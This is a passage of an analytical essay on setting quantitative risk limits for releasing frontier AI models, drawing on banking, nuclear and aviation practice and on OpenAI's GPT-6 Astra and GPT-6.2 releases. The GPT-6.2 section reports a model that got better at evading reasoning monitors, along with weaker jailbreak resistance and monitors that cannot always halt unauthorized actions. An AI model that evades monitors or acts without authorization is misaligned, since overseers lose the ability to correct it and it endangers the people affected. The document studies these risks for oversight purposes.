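The Basel Committee decides how far back a bank's historical data must go, and the exchange, not the trader, chose SPAN's 16 situations. But an AI developer usually chooses its own experts. Max-ES gives it a reason to leave out pessimists, and an average gives it a reason to add optimists. Under either rule, somebody else should choose the experts, or the developer should commit to a list before any of them gives an estimate.

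A worst-case distribution can also be more pessimistic than any single expert's. *Model Aggregation for Risk Evaluation and Robust Optimization* (2022), by Mao, Wang and Wu, compares taking the highest risk figure from any model with first combining all the models into one cautious distribution and calculating the risk from that. In one version of this distribution, the probability of exceeding each size of loss is the highest that any model assigns. For the three groups, both methods give the same result, because the pessimists assign the highest probability at every size of loss.

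The choice of method matters when experts worry about different things. Suppose one group puts a biological attack at 1% and loss of control at 0.1%, while another puts them at 0.1% and 0.5%. Their ES figures are $509 billion and $479 billion, so Max-ES is $509 billion. The ES of the cautious distribution is $668 billion, because it combines each group's greatest fear. The developer can also use this single distribution for simulations or with other risk measures, but neither group believes in it, and the developer would have trouble defending it to either.

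### Weighting experts by their record

A developer could give more weight to experts who have been right before. In the best-known method, Roger Cooke's classical model, experts also answer test questions whose answers the researchers already know, and those who answer more accurately get more weight. This works if skill at the test questions carries over to questions about the AI model's risks.

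There is little evidence that forecasters' past accuracy helps decide whose probabilities of catastrophe to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on those 38 and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero.

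Which experts a developer trusts can also depend on whether it tests them on AI progress or on laboratory work. In the tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that score by then. Superforecasters did better than virologists in the survey by Parry and colleagues, which asked for predictions of the laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no significant help. In that trial, 5.2% of novices with AI finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. The median superforecaster had predicted 16% with AI and 8% without, and the median virologist 40% and 30%, although these groups were small and the differences between them noisy.

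The 15 people who had predicted the trial best also disagreed with each other. Their median probability for the large outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel, but their upper quartile (0.725%) was more than 70 times their lower quartile (0.01%).

Combining forecasts is better supported than trying to pick the best forecasters. In the tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. This favors using the median, which for Model M gives $240 billion and a decision to release. But the median would be the same if the pessimists said 10% instead of 1%, so it ignores extreme estimates just as VaR ignores extreme losses. Ignoring them rarely reduced accuracy in the tournament, since many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

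### Excluding or discounting implausible models

Another way to restrain an extreme expert is a plausibility limit, which admits a probability model only if it fits the historical record well enough. The earlier upper bound of about 6% a year, based on 50 years without a large biological attack, would exclude an expert who put the past risk at 10% a year. It would not exclude the pessimists, because the chance of 50 years without such an attack is 61% if the risk is 1% a year and 95% if it is 0.1%.

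The developer could weight the three groups by those chances. If it started with equal confidence in each, 50 quiet years would shift the weights to 39% for the optimists, 36% for the middle group and 25% for the pessimists. The averaged probability of an attack would fall from 0.47% to 0.40% and ES from $306 billion to $279 billion, which is within the limit. A small shift in confidence would therefore reverse the decision. Using these weights also means assuming that the year ahead will resemble the past 50, which is what people dispute about AI.

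A *penalty* is gentler than exclusion. The developer subtracts an amount γ(Q) from each model's figure, larger for less credible models, and then takes the maximum:

ρ(L) = max [ES_Q(L) − γ(Q)], over all Q in 𝒬

Suppose the penalty is $250 billion for the pessimists and zero for the others. The three figures become $160 billion, $240 billion and $259 billion. The result is still the pessimists' figure, now $259 billion, and Model M passes.

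A fixed penalty matters less as the stakes rise. If every loss in Model M's table doubled, the pessimists' figure would be about $1,017 billion before the penalty and $767 billion after it, almost three times the earlier result. Under positive homogeneity the result would exactly double, so the measure lacks that property and is not coherent. This may be acceptable, because it is reasonable to give pessimists more weight when more is at stake. SPAN's 35%, by contrast, discounts an extreme loss by the same proportion whatever its size.

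The size of the penalty is hard to choose, and it can change the decision. Lowering it from $250 billion to $200 billion would raise the result from $259 billion to $309 billion and stop the release. One established approach makes the penalty grow with a model's statistical distance from a reference model, but someone still has to choose the reference and decide how many dollars each unit of distance is worth. The $259 billion is also not anyone's estimate of Model M's risk, and Fadina and colleagues warn that a penalized figure for a single model is hard to interpret and should not be used alone.

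For Model M, I would rather see the developer — no formula can supply the missing evidence —

 publish the average as its main figure, with Max-ES beside it, so that readers can see how much of the decision depends on one group.

### Finding the source of the disagreement

Before combining the estimates, the developer can ask why they differ. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI governance research organization GovAI, recommends quantitative estimates partly because they can reveal which premises experts disagree on.

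Suppose the optimists expect 0.2 serious attempts at a biological attack per year, each with a 0.5% chance of success, which gives about a 0.1% chance of a successful attack per year. The pessimists expect 0.4 attempts, each with a 2.5% chance of success, which gives about 1%. Most of this tenfold gap comes from disagreement about the chance of success, which laboratory studies can at least narrow. If the results led the pessimists to accept 0.5%, their estimate would fall to 0.2%. That would still be twice the optimists' estimate, because the two groups would still disagree about how many people will try, which laboratory studies can't settle.

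Experts may also disagree because they are answering different questions. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported a survey of 46 experts and 22 top forecasters. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25%. With protections against jailbreaks and a legal duty for gene-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders, the experts' median estimate was 0.4%. Two experts who agreed about everything else could therefore differ threefold because they assumed different safeguards, so the developer should specify the safeguards before asking for estimates.

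Expert estimates sometimes change little even after a result that experts said would change them. In the same survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. Parry and colleagues ran their survey after that, and the median was still 0.3%. The panels and questions were not identical, so this does not prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it suggests that a developer should not count on a test result to move expert opinion as far as the experts predict.

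Parry and colleagues saw opinions converge. Three months after their first survey, they showed participants the results of the laboratory trial along with one another's forecasts. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%, but the range became notably narrower. Because participants saw the results and the forecasts together, we can't tell how much they converged because of the evidence and how much because they moved toward the group. If they mostly moved toward the group, Max-ES would fall without any new reason to think the danger was smaller. A developer should therefore keep both the original and the revised estimates.

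## Allowing for causes shared by several scenarios

The calculations so far have treated Model M's four threat scenarios as independent. Real scenarios rarely are, because they can share a *common cause*, a single failure that raises the risk in several of them. Experts who agreed on every probability in Model M's table could therefore still disagree about whether the disasters would happen together.

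Theft of a model's weights could lead to several scenarios. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's classifiers or account checks. The thief could use it for fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons, or sell it to people who would. A faulty safeguard can also contribute to several scenarios. If one classifier screens requests about both viruses and power grids, a way to evade it on one topic may also work on the other.

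Weak testing can lower the estimates in every scenario at once. Abilities also tend to rise together. Jackson and colleagues expect a model that is useful for writing malware to be useful for evading detection too. They note that most current risk models assume independence, and that this is rarely justified.

Extra safeguards help less than they seem to if they share weaknesses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so the other nine add nothing to the first. They also compared seven techniques for making AI behave as intended with seven conditions that could defeat them, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions threaten several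 techniques. Their analysis was theoretical and did not measure how often the techniques fail together.

Software provides more direct evidence. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers separately write versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by five AI coding agents running 23 models, and also found substantial shared failures. The paper also cites research which found that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. A developer that uses AI to screen requests, monitor behavior and grade tests therefore can't assume that one model will catch what another misses.

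### The chance of at least one disaster

Even without knowing how scenarios are connected, a developer can put bounds on the chance that at least one of them happens:

max(p₁, …, pₖ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + … + pₖ

The chance that at least one scenario happens in a given year can't be lower than the probability of the most likely scenario. It equals that probability if the other scenarios happen only in years when the most likely one does. The chance can't be higher than the sum of the scenarios' probabilities (the union bound), which it reaches only if no two scenarios ever happen in the same year. For Model M, the bounds are 20% and 22.4%, and the chance would be 21.9% if the scenarios were independent.

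Now take the five scenarios that each passed a separate limit of 1%. Each has a 0.8% chance of happening in a year, so the bounds are 0.8% and 4%. Suppose each would cause a loss of $100 billion. The expected loss is $4 billion however the scenarios are related, but the other figures change:

| How the scenarios are related | Chance of at least one | 99% VaR (billions of dollars) | 99% ES (billions of dollars) |
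|---|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same year | 4.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Independent | 3.9% | 100 | 106 |
| Always together | 0.8% | 0 | 400 |

If the scenarios are independent, every one of the worst 1% of years has at least one disaster, and a few have two or more, which raises the average loss from $100 billion to about $106 billion. If they always happen together, 0.8% of years cost $500 billion and the rest cost nothing:

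(0.8% × 500 + 0.2% × 0) / 1% = 400

A developer that refused to release any model with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe would reject the independent version and approve the one whose disasters all happen together. A limit on VaR could lead to the same mistake. Under either rule, a developer could improve its figure by making all five scenarios depend on a single safeguard, as long as each scenario's probability stayed at 0.8%. But the average loss in its worst years would almost quadruple.

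ES rises, as it should, when scenarios share causes, but the size of the rise depends on the level. Model M's 97.5% ES is $240 billion, and dependence can barely raise it because its maximum is $241 billion. At the 99.9% level, dependence could raise ES from $2,004 billion to $3,051 billion. A developer worried about common causes should therefore calculate ES at more than one level.

All these figures are based on the assumption that losses add up. An epidemic during a blackout could cause a greater loss than the sum of their separate losses, because hospitals without power can treat fewer patients. To allow for this, the developer has to give the combination its own, larger loss.

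### Basel's half-and-half formula

Banks face the same problem, since shares, bonds and currencies that normally move separately can all lose value in a crisis. When the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision replaced value at risk (VaR) with expected shortfall (ES), it also limited how far banks could count diversification as reducing their risk. The calculation is in *Internal models approach*, the chapter of the committee's rules for banks that use their own models.

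The bank first calculates one ES for everything it trades, using its own estimates of how prices move together in a year of severe stress. It then calculates a separate ES for each of five classes of risk: interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads (the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay). The result is half the first figure plus half the sum of the separate ones:

0.5 × ES(everything together) + 0.5 × (ES₁ + ES₂ + ES₃ + ES₄ + ES₅)

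In a 2018 talk, Ruodu Wang described the sum as the worst case of dependence, in which no class of risk offsets another. For the five AI scenarios, each has a 99% ES of $80 billion on its own, so the sum is $400 billion, the same as when they always happen together. The formula gives

0.5 × 106 + 0.5 × 400 = 253

The one-half is a convention, and nothing in the calculation shows that $253 billion is closer to the truth than $150 billion or $350 billion. Its main advantage is that a developer that insisted its scenarios were independent could lower the figure from $400 billion to $253 billion, but no further.

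A bank can estimate the diversified half from daily prices, but an AI developer has no record of years with several AI disasters, so it would probably have to use the independent figure. That figure is close to the lowest possible value, $100 billion, so nearly all the caution in the formula would come from the other half.

### A separate charge for poorly measured risks

Some of a bank's risks have too few recorded prices to go into its expected shortfall (ES) model. For each of these risks, the Basel Committee requires a stress scenario at least as cautious as the ES used for other risks. If the supervisor does not accept the bank's scenario, the bank must use the maximum possible loss. The bank combines the resulting capital charges and adds the result to its modeled figure, with no reduction for diversification between the two.

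Banks may treat some risks specific to individual companies as uncorrelated. For the rest, with charges S₁, S₂ and so on, the formula is

√[(0.6 × ΣSₖ)² + 0.64 × ΣSₖ²]

Charges of $30 million and $40 million, for example, combine to $58 million. Adding them would give $70 million, and treating them as uncorrelated would give $50 million.

The principle suits AI well, because a higher charge for having little evidence gives a developer a reason to gather more, but the formula can understate the combined risk of rare scenarios. Model M's biological attack and loss of control scenarios have separate 97.5% ES figures of $120 billion and $80 billion, which the formula combines into $166 billion. Their true combined ES is $200 billion even if they are independent, because the years in which either occurs all fall within the worst 2.5%, so a developer should add the charges for such rare scenarios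 in full.

The maximum-loss rule is also hard to apply to AI. The most an investor can lose on a bond is the price paid for it, but the maximum loss from losing control of an AI model may be human extinction. No developer could include that loss in its total and stay within a risk limit, so the rule would in effect ban any model that might cause extinction.

### Common causes in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants have spare pumps and generators in case one fails, but a flood or a repeated maintenance mistake can disable the spares as well. Engineers have modeled such failures explicitly since the 1970s. In the *beta-factor method*, they assume that a share β of each component's failures comes from common causes that disable the whole group, and that the rest are independent. If each of two pumps has a probability q of failing when needed, then

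P(both fail) ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]²

Suppose q is 1%. With no common causes, both pumps fail 0.01% of the time. If β is 2%, both fail about 0.03% of the time, three times as often, and common causes account for two-thirds of those double failures.

The beta-factor method allows only for common causes that disable every component. The *alpha-factor model*, which O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, call one of the most widely adopted, also covers causes that disable some of them. In a group of m components, αₖ is the share of failure events that disable exactly k:

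αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Here nₖ is the number of such events on record. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an α₂ of 1.07% for pairs of motor-driven pumps. Each of those events counts as two pump failures, so β is about 2%, as in the example.

These estimates come from a database of real common-cause failures, which Idaho National Laboratory staff compile from the event reports that plants file with the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, and from other equipment records. The estimates vary widely by cause and component. According to Ma and colleagues, the starting estimates for environmental causes, such as heat or debris, are two to three times higher than the general ones, while those for pumps are 40% to 70% lower. An AI developer therefore can't apply a β estimated for pumps to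 classifiers.

Recent data are also scarce. The database has 164 common-cause failures for 1997–2001 but only 13 for 2017–2020, two of which were complete failures. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues warn that it will make estimation increasingly difficult and may require a new method. Errors can go in either direction, and the NRC has noted that uncertainty in its models could sometimes make common causes look more likely than they are.

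### Common causes in the five AI scenarios

A developer can apply the same idea to the five threat scenarios by assuming that a share β of each scenario's 0.8% probability comes from a cause that triggers all five, and that the rest comes from causes that are independent between scenarios.

| β | Chance of at least one | 99% ES (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.9% | 106 |
| 10% | 3.6% | 137 |
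| 50% | 2.4% | 262 |
| 100% | 0.8% | 400 |

Basel's figure of $253 billion corresponds to a β of about 47%. A developer that adopts the half-and-half formula in effect assumes that nearly half of each scenario's risk comes from a cause that triggers all the scenarios.

Few common causes would make all five disasters certain. If a thief stole the model's weights, each disaster would become more likely, but most might still not happen. Suppose theft occurs in 2% of years, and each scenario has a probability of 20% in those years and 0.41% in all others. Each scenario still has an overall probability of 0.8%. The chance of at least one disaster is 3.3%, and the 99% ES is $167 billion.

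This calculation is more useful than a single β because it separates the chance of theft from its consequences, and a security team can work on each. Ma and colleagues similarly want analysts of nuclear plants to model the connection explicitly when one digital control system affects several others. A developer that knows one classifier protects against all five scenarios should likewise include the classifier's failure as a separate event and keep β for connections it can't identify.

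### Finding the data, or managing without it

To estimate β, a developer would need a log of safeguard failures that records the cause of each and how many scenarios it affected. It could start with jailbreaks, by trying each one that works on a given topic against all the others. Suppose testers find 200 jailbreaks, of which 150 work on only one of five topics, 30 work on two and 20 work on all five. That makes 310 successes in total:

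150 × 1 + 30 × 2 + 20 × 5 = 310

The 20 general jailbreaks account for 100 of them, so β for the classifiers is about 32%. This estimate describes classifier failures rather than disasters, and real attackers may use different methods from the testers, but it is still better evidence than a guess.

Weight thefts and monitoring failures are too rare for one company to estimate much from its own records. Developers would have to pool their records, as nuclear plants do, and a regulator might have to require it because companies are reluctant to publicize their failures. Developers would also have to record when one flaw affected several companies. The nuclear database counts failures within single reactor units, so Idaho National Laboratory is planning a separate study of causes that affect more than one unit.

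The half-and-half formula needs less data, but a good diversified figure would require evidence about how the scenarios are related. The number of pairs grows from ten with five scenarios to 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues warn that modeling these connections can introduce new quantities so uncertain that they defeat the purpose. A developer without data should therefore not fill a table with guessed correlations.

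The developer can instead calculate ES twice, first assuming the scenarios are independent and then assuming they always happen together. For the five scenarios, these figures are $106 billion and $400 billion. With a limit of $500 billion, the model passes under both assumptions. With a limit of $200 billion, the decision depends on how much the scenarios share causes, and the developer can either use the higher figure or change the system to make shared causes less likely.

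To find what to change, the developer can list each failure that would, on its own, weaken its protection in more than one scenario. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of a safety goal that no single failure should cause loss of life, which requires much the same search. If one classifier appears throughout the list, adding a second with a different design and training data might reduce the risk more than spending another year estimating β.

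A second classifier does not correct the errors that weak testing introduces into the probability estimates. A developer can allow for these errors by raising all the probabilities together. Doubling every probability in Model M's table would raise its expected loss from $6.2 billion to $12.4 billion and its 97.5% ES from $240 billion to $435 billion. If more effort on a cybersecurity test raises the score sharply, the developer should suspect that the biology score is too low as well, especially if the same team ran both tests.

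## Setting the limit and choosing the form of release

A developer deciding whether to release Model M needs a risk limit to compare with the model's 97.5% ES of $240 billion. It also has to decide what to do with a model that exceeds the limit. Ziosi and colleagues place the choice of criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone identifies or measures a risk. This order matters because a developer that chooses its limit after seeing the results can always choose one that its model meets.

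### Where a limit can come from

Aviation regulators use an absolute limit. A failure that would destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion flight hours or less. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Limits like these give the public the same protection regardless of which company builds the machine or how much it hopes to earn.

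In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposed treating the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly probability is above 1 in 5,000. Model M's biological attack has a yearly probability of about 1 in 333 and a loss equivalent to 100,000 deaths, so it would exceed this limit by a wide margin.

However, an absolute limit is only as useful as the estimates compared with it. Aircraft engineers can run parts for thousands of hours and calculate how often a part and its backup will fail together, but no AI developer can show that the chance of a biological attack is below 1 in 5,000. An absolute limit also gives a developer no reason to make a model safer once the model meets it.

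British safety law addresses that last problem by requiring employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". An employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a new classifier would halve the probability of a biological attack aided by Model M, lowering the expected loss by $1.5 billion a year. The developer would have to add the classifier if it cost $200 million a year, but could refuse if it cost $50 billion. The requirement becomes stricter as safeguards get cheaper. But a developer could adopt every reasonable safeguard and still have a model too dangerous to release, so the HSE combines this rule with an upper limit on the risk it will tolerate.

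A developer can also compare the risk with the benefits. Holding a model back loses those benefits, and the loss can be large in cybersecurity, since a model that could help criminals break into a hospital's network could also help the hospital fix the flaw first. But everyday benefits are large and nearly certain, so they can outweigh a substantial chance of catastrophe. If Model M were worth $50 billion a year to its users, that would far exceed its expected loss of $6.2 billion, and the model would still pass if the probability of a biological attack were 4.6% instead of 0.3%. The benefits and the deaths would also fall mostly on different people, and the developer would be estimating the value of its own product.

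The remaining approach is to limit only the marginal risk. If criminals can already get the same help from a free model, holding Model M back protects nobody. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows for this argument. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

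If every developer reasons this way, the total risk can keep growing. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a biological attack. Each company can truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they have added one percentage point, more than three times Model M's figure. Two companies with equally capable models could each claim to add no risk because the other's model is available.

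A fixed baseline does not rise with each new release, so the contributions of successive models stay visible. For its CB-2 threshold, Anthropic suggests measuring a model's help against what a team could do using only the best AI of 2023. However, a developer using a fixed baseline may withhold help that criminals can easily get elsewhere.

An upper limit on absolute risk, with a duty to reduce the risk further where reasonably practicable, avoids the worst weaknesses of each approach. Developers can still consider benefits and marginal risk when the absolute risk is below the limit, but neither should justify exceeding it.

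### From a risk limit to a test score

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung consider a limit on risk more principled than a capability threshold because it directly defines how much harm is too much. But risk is harder to estimate reliably than capability, so they recommend that developers set the risk limit first, use it to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions about particular models.

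For Model M, suppose the limit on the probability of a biological attack is 0.5% a year. The most pessimistic group of experts expected 0.4 serious attempts a year, so at most 1.25% of attempts may succeed:

0.4 × 1.25% = 0.5%

The developer would then ask experts which score on a virology or laboratory test corresponds to a 1.25% success rate with the safeguards in place. That score becomes the capability threshold, so staff testing the next model only have to compare its score with the threshold.

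The experts still have to guess, but they do so before any particular release depends on their answer. The threshold can also go out of date. If the expected number of attempts doubled, the highest acceptable success rate would fall to 0.625%, and the developer would have to lower the threshold.

### How large a safety margin?

The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin that covers weak testing, failed safeguards, and changes in the model, such as abilities it gains after the assessment. The Code does not specify how large the margin must be.

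Suppose Model M's developer would tolerate an ES of at most $400 billion. With a margin of 25%, its working limit is $300 billion, the figure in the earlier examples. The margin is large enough only if the true ES is no more than a third higher than the estimate. Doubling every probability in Model M's table, as before, gives an ES of $435 billion, which exceeds the $400 billion maximum. To allow for errors that large, the developer would need a working limit of $200 billion, and Model M would fail.

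The size of the margin can therefore decide the outcome, so the developer should base it on evidence about past errors. If more thorough testing has typically raised the developer's risk estimates by half, a 25% margin is too small. The developer should also avoid counting the same doubt twice. The pessimistic experts may have given a high probability because they already suspected weak testing. If so, doubling all their probabilities would raise ES from $509 billion to $968 billion, and part of the increase would count that suspicion again.

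### Grades instead of pass or fail

Under a single limit, a developer would release a model with an ES of $299 billion and refuse one at $301 billion, although nobody can estimate ES that precisely. The US Federal Reserve once used a pass-or-fail rule for large banks too. It could publicly object to a bank's plan for paying shareholders if a stress test showed the bank's capital falling below a minimum. It could also object to poor planning, as it did in 2018 with Deutsche Bank's US business. After an objection, the bank needed the Fed's permission to pay shareholders.

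In 2020, the Fed replaced objections based on the test's figures with the *stress capital buffer*, an amount of capital that each large bank must hold above its basic minimum:

buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (starting capital ratio − lowest ratio in the test + four quarters of planned dividends)

Each figure is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments adjusted for risk. Suppose a bank's capital ratio falls from 12% to 8.5% in the test, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5%. Its buffer is 12 − 8.5 + 0.5 = 4%. The basic minimum is 4.5%, so the bank needs at least 8.5%, plus a surcharge if it is one of the very largest. If its capital falls below that level, automatic limits on its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses take effect and tighten as the shortfall grows.

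The Fed wanted to merge the stress test with its ordinary capital rules, and said the change would cut a large bank's capital requirements from 13 to 8. It had also begun to phase out objections to poor planning, arguing that most large banks had improved and ordinary supervision could handle the rest. The buffer makes better use of the test, because a bank that loses more capital in the test has to hold more, even if it would have passed under the old rule. But a percentage doesn't put the same pressure on banks as public failure did. Lael Brainard, the only governor to vote against the new rule, warned that it would let large banks reduce their capital.

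An AI developer could use a graded rule to choose the form of release. It might release a model to everyone if its ES is at most $300 billion, limit the most dangerous abilities to vetted users if its ES is between $300 billion and $600 billion, and not release the model if its ES is higher. The restricted version is a different system, so the developer would have to assess it again and show that its ES is within $300 billion. Without the top band, a developer could always find some form of release for a model that is too dangerous. The comparison with banks is also imperfect, since capital absorbs a loss after it happens, while restrictions on a model can only make the loss less likely or smaller.

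### What a limited release can show

A developer can restrict a release by vetting users, opening access in stages or adding safeguards. Any of these should lead to a new assessment, because each changes the probabilities of different harms. For example, vetting may make a biological attack less likely, but it does not stop a misaligned model from acting on its own.

Staged release also lets the developer learn from each stage, though how much it learns depends on the risk. Suppose 100 vetted organizations use Model M for three months without serious misuse. That is 25 organization-years of use, so the 95% upper bound on the rate of serious misuse is about 3/25, or 12% per organization per year. This bound is too high to be reassuring, and it applies only to organizations that passed the vetting, not to the people the developer is worried about.

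The early stages are more useful for testing the safeguards. In three months, the developer could find out how often its classifiers block legitimate work and whether its monitors detect the small problems that occur. But it should not treat three months without a serious incident as evidence that a rare catastrophe has become less likely.

### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how a company can release a model at its highest danger rating without giving everyone its full abilities. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The company had paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it kept some larger runs on hold for longer, restarting one on August 28. It released Astra on September 3.

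OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the evidence for Astra's Critical rating. In one test, staff gave Astra a browser's source code and standard research tools, but no expert advice. Astra built a working attack in 29 hours, but the version it attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The evidence was mixed, and OpenAI made the cautious choice by rating Astra Critical.

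Most of the restrictions concern what people can do with Astra. OpenAI blocks anyone outside its trusted access program from using it to run large-scale automated searches for software flaws or to chain flaws into an attack. Organizations can apply to join the program, and individuals can verify their identity. Members need extra account security to use the main tier, Daybreak Blue. OpenAI applies a stricter setting than the standard one to accounts that seem risky.

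In the standard access tier, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small program that shows a flaw is real. In the Daybreak Blue tier, it completed 92%. The figure for simulated attacks on behalf of defenders rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a separate test of advanced cybersecurity work, so vetted users did not get everything the model could do.

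OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm. A malicious person might use it, or it might take harmful actions that nobody had authorized. The company's catastrophic scenarios include a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. The Safety Advisory Group drew on an internal report about the safeguards to make its recommendation, and the company's leadership then decided the safeguards were sufficient. The public summary of that report does not give a probability for any of these scenarios or a limit on their combined risk.

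The public case depends mainly on how hard the safeguards are to get around. Four private companies searched for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches found new techniques that got Astra to help develop exploits, and the company then added protections against them. Its testers could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which ordinary attackers can't. One part of this work took an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on a specialized chip). This is good evidence that finding a jailbreak would take a lot of work, but not that none exists, and OpenAI thinks some probably do.

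The monitoring for unauthorized actions by the model also has gaps. The monitor runs while the model works, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. For some requests made through OpenAI's API, it can send an alert but cannot automatically pause the work.

In effect, OpenAI reduced the risk as far as it thought reasonable, but did not publish an upper limit on it. Outsiders can see that it delayed the model and added many safeguards, but they can't tell how much remaining risk would have stopped the release.

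OpenAI deliberately started with strict settings. It expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and planned to widen access later. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a specialized security model that the company introduced on November 5, with access through Daybreak and a separate system card. Assessing this model separately was sensible because Astra's safety results do not automatically apply to a version built to find exploitable flaws.

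### GPT-6.2 and a harder trade-off

On November 17, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Both models reached Critical for cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

Some of the safety evidence was worse than for the previous model. OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had fallen, so it changed when the models refuse high-risk requests. In at least some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. Mowshowitz credited the company for reporting the problems plainly and thought the change in refusals had partly fixed the jailbreak problem. He doubted that the added monitoring and alignment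 checks would be enough "if it mattered most".

The new safeguards may have made up for the setbacks. But OpenAI has not published a figure for the remaining risk of either model, so outsiders can't tell which is safer. Over a series of releases, each model could be slightly more capable and slightly harder to monitor than the last, and these changes could together use up the safety margin even if no single result looks alarming.

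### Who may set the limit

Most of the losses in Model M's table would fall on people who had no say in its release, which is a good reason not to let the developer alone decide how much loss is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as ultimately the most legitimate bodies to set such limits. Regulators can also limit the total risk from the whole industry. If 20 developers each released a model with an independent 0.3% yearly chance of enabling a biological attack, the chance of at least one attack in a given year would be almost 6%, even if every developer stayed within its own limit.

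Anthropic takes a similar view, although it sets its own rules for now. It thinks third parties should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. It also wants countries to agree on standards of evidence, so that developers do not benefit from the weakest ones. It suggests that, until governments act, auditors or standards organizations could review the arguments under voluntary agreements.

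California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves more of the choice to companies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the approach: companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The argument for this approach is that companies have much of the technical expertise, and that detailed rules could lock in ineffective methods while AI is changing quickly. But officials can check only definite claims. They could verify whether a developer followed its own $300 billion limit, but would have much more trouble verifying that its safeguards were "sufficient".

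Three proposals in Congress would strengthen the federal role: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None had become law by early December.

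A regulator with the power to block models still has to decide how much risk is too much. If it decides case by case without a stated limit, developers won't know what they have to show, or the public how much risk it has accepted. A company committee has the same problem. It would be reasonable for the regulator to set the limit and the safety margin, the developer to estimate the risk, and outside evaluators to challenge the estimates.

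### The decision on Model M

Suppose a regulator sets Model M's limits before anyone sees the results. The separate limits are 25% for fraud, 2.5% for a cyberattack, 0.5% for a biological attack and 0.2% for loss of control, as in the earlier example. The limit on 97.5% ES is $300 billion, including the safety margin. The first two rules in the table use the middle group's probabilities, while Max-ES uses the highest figure from any of the three groups.

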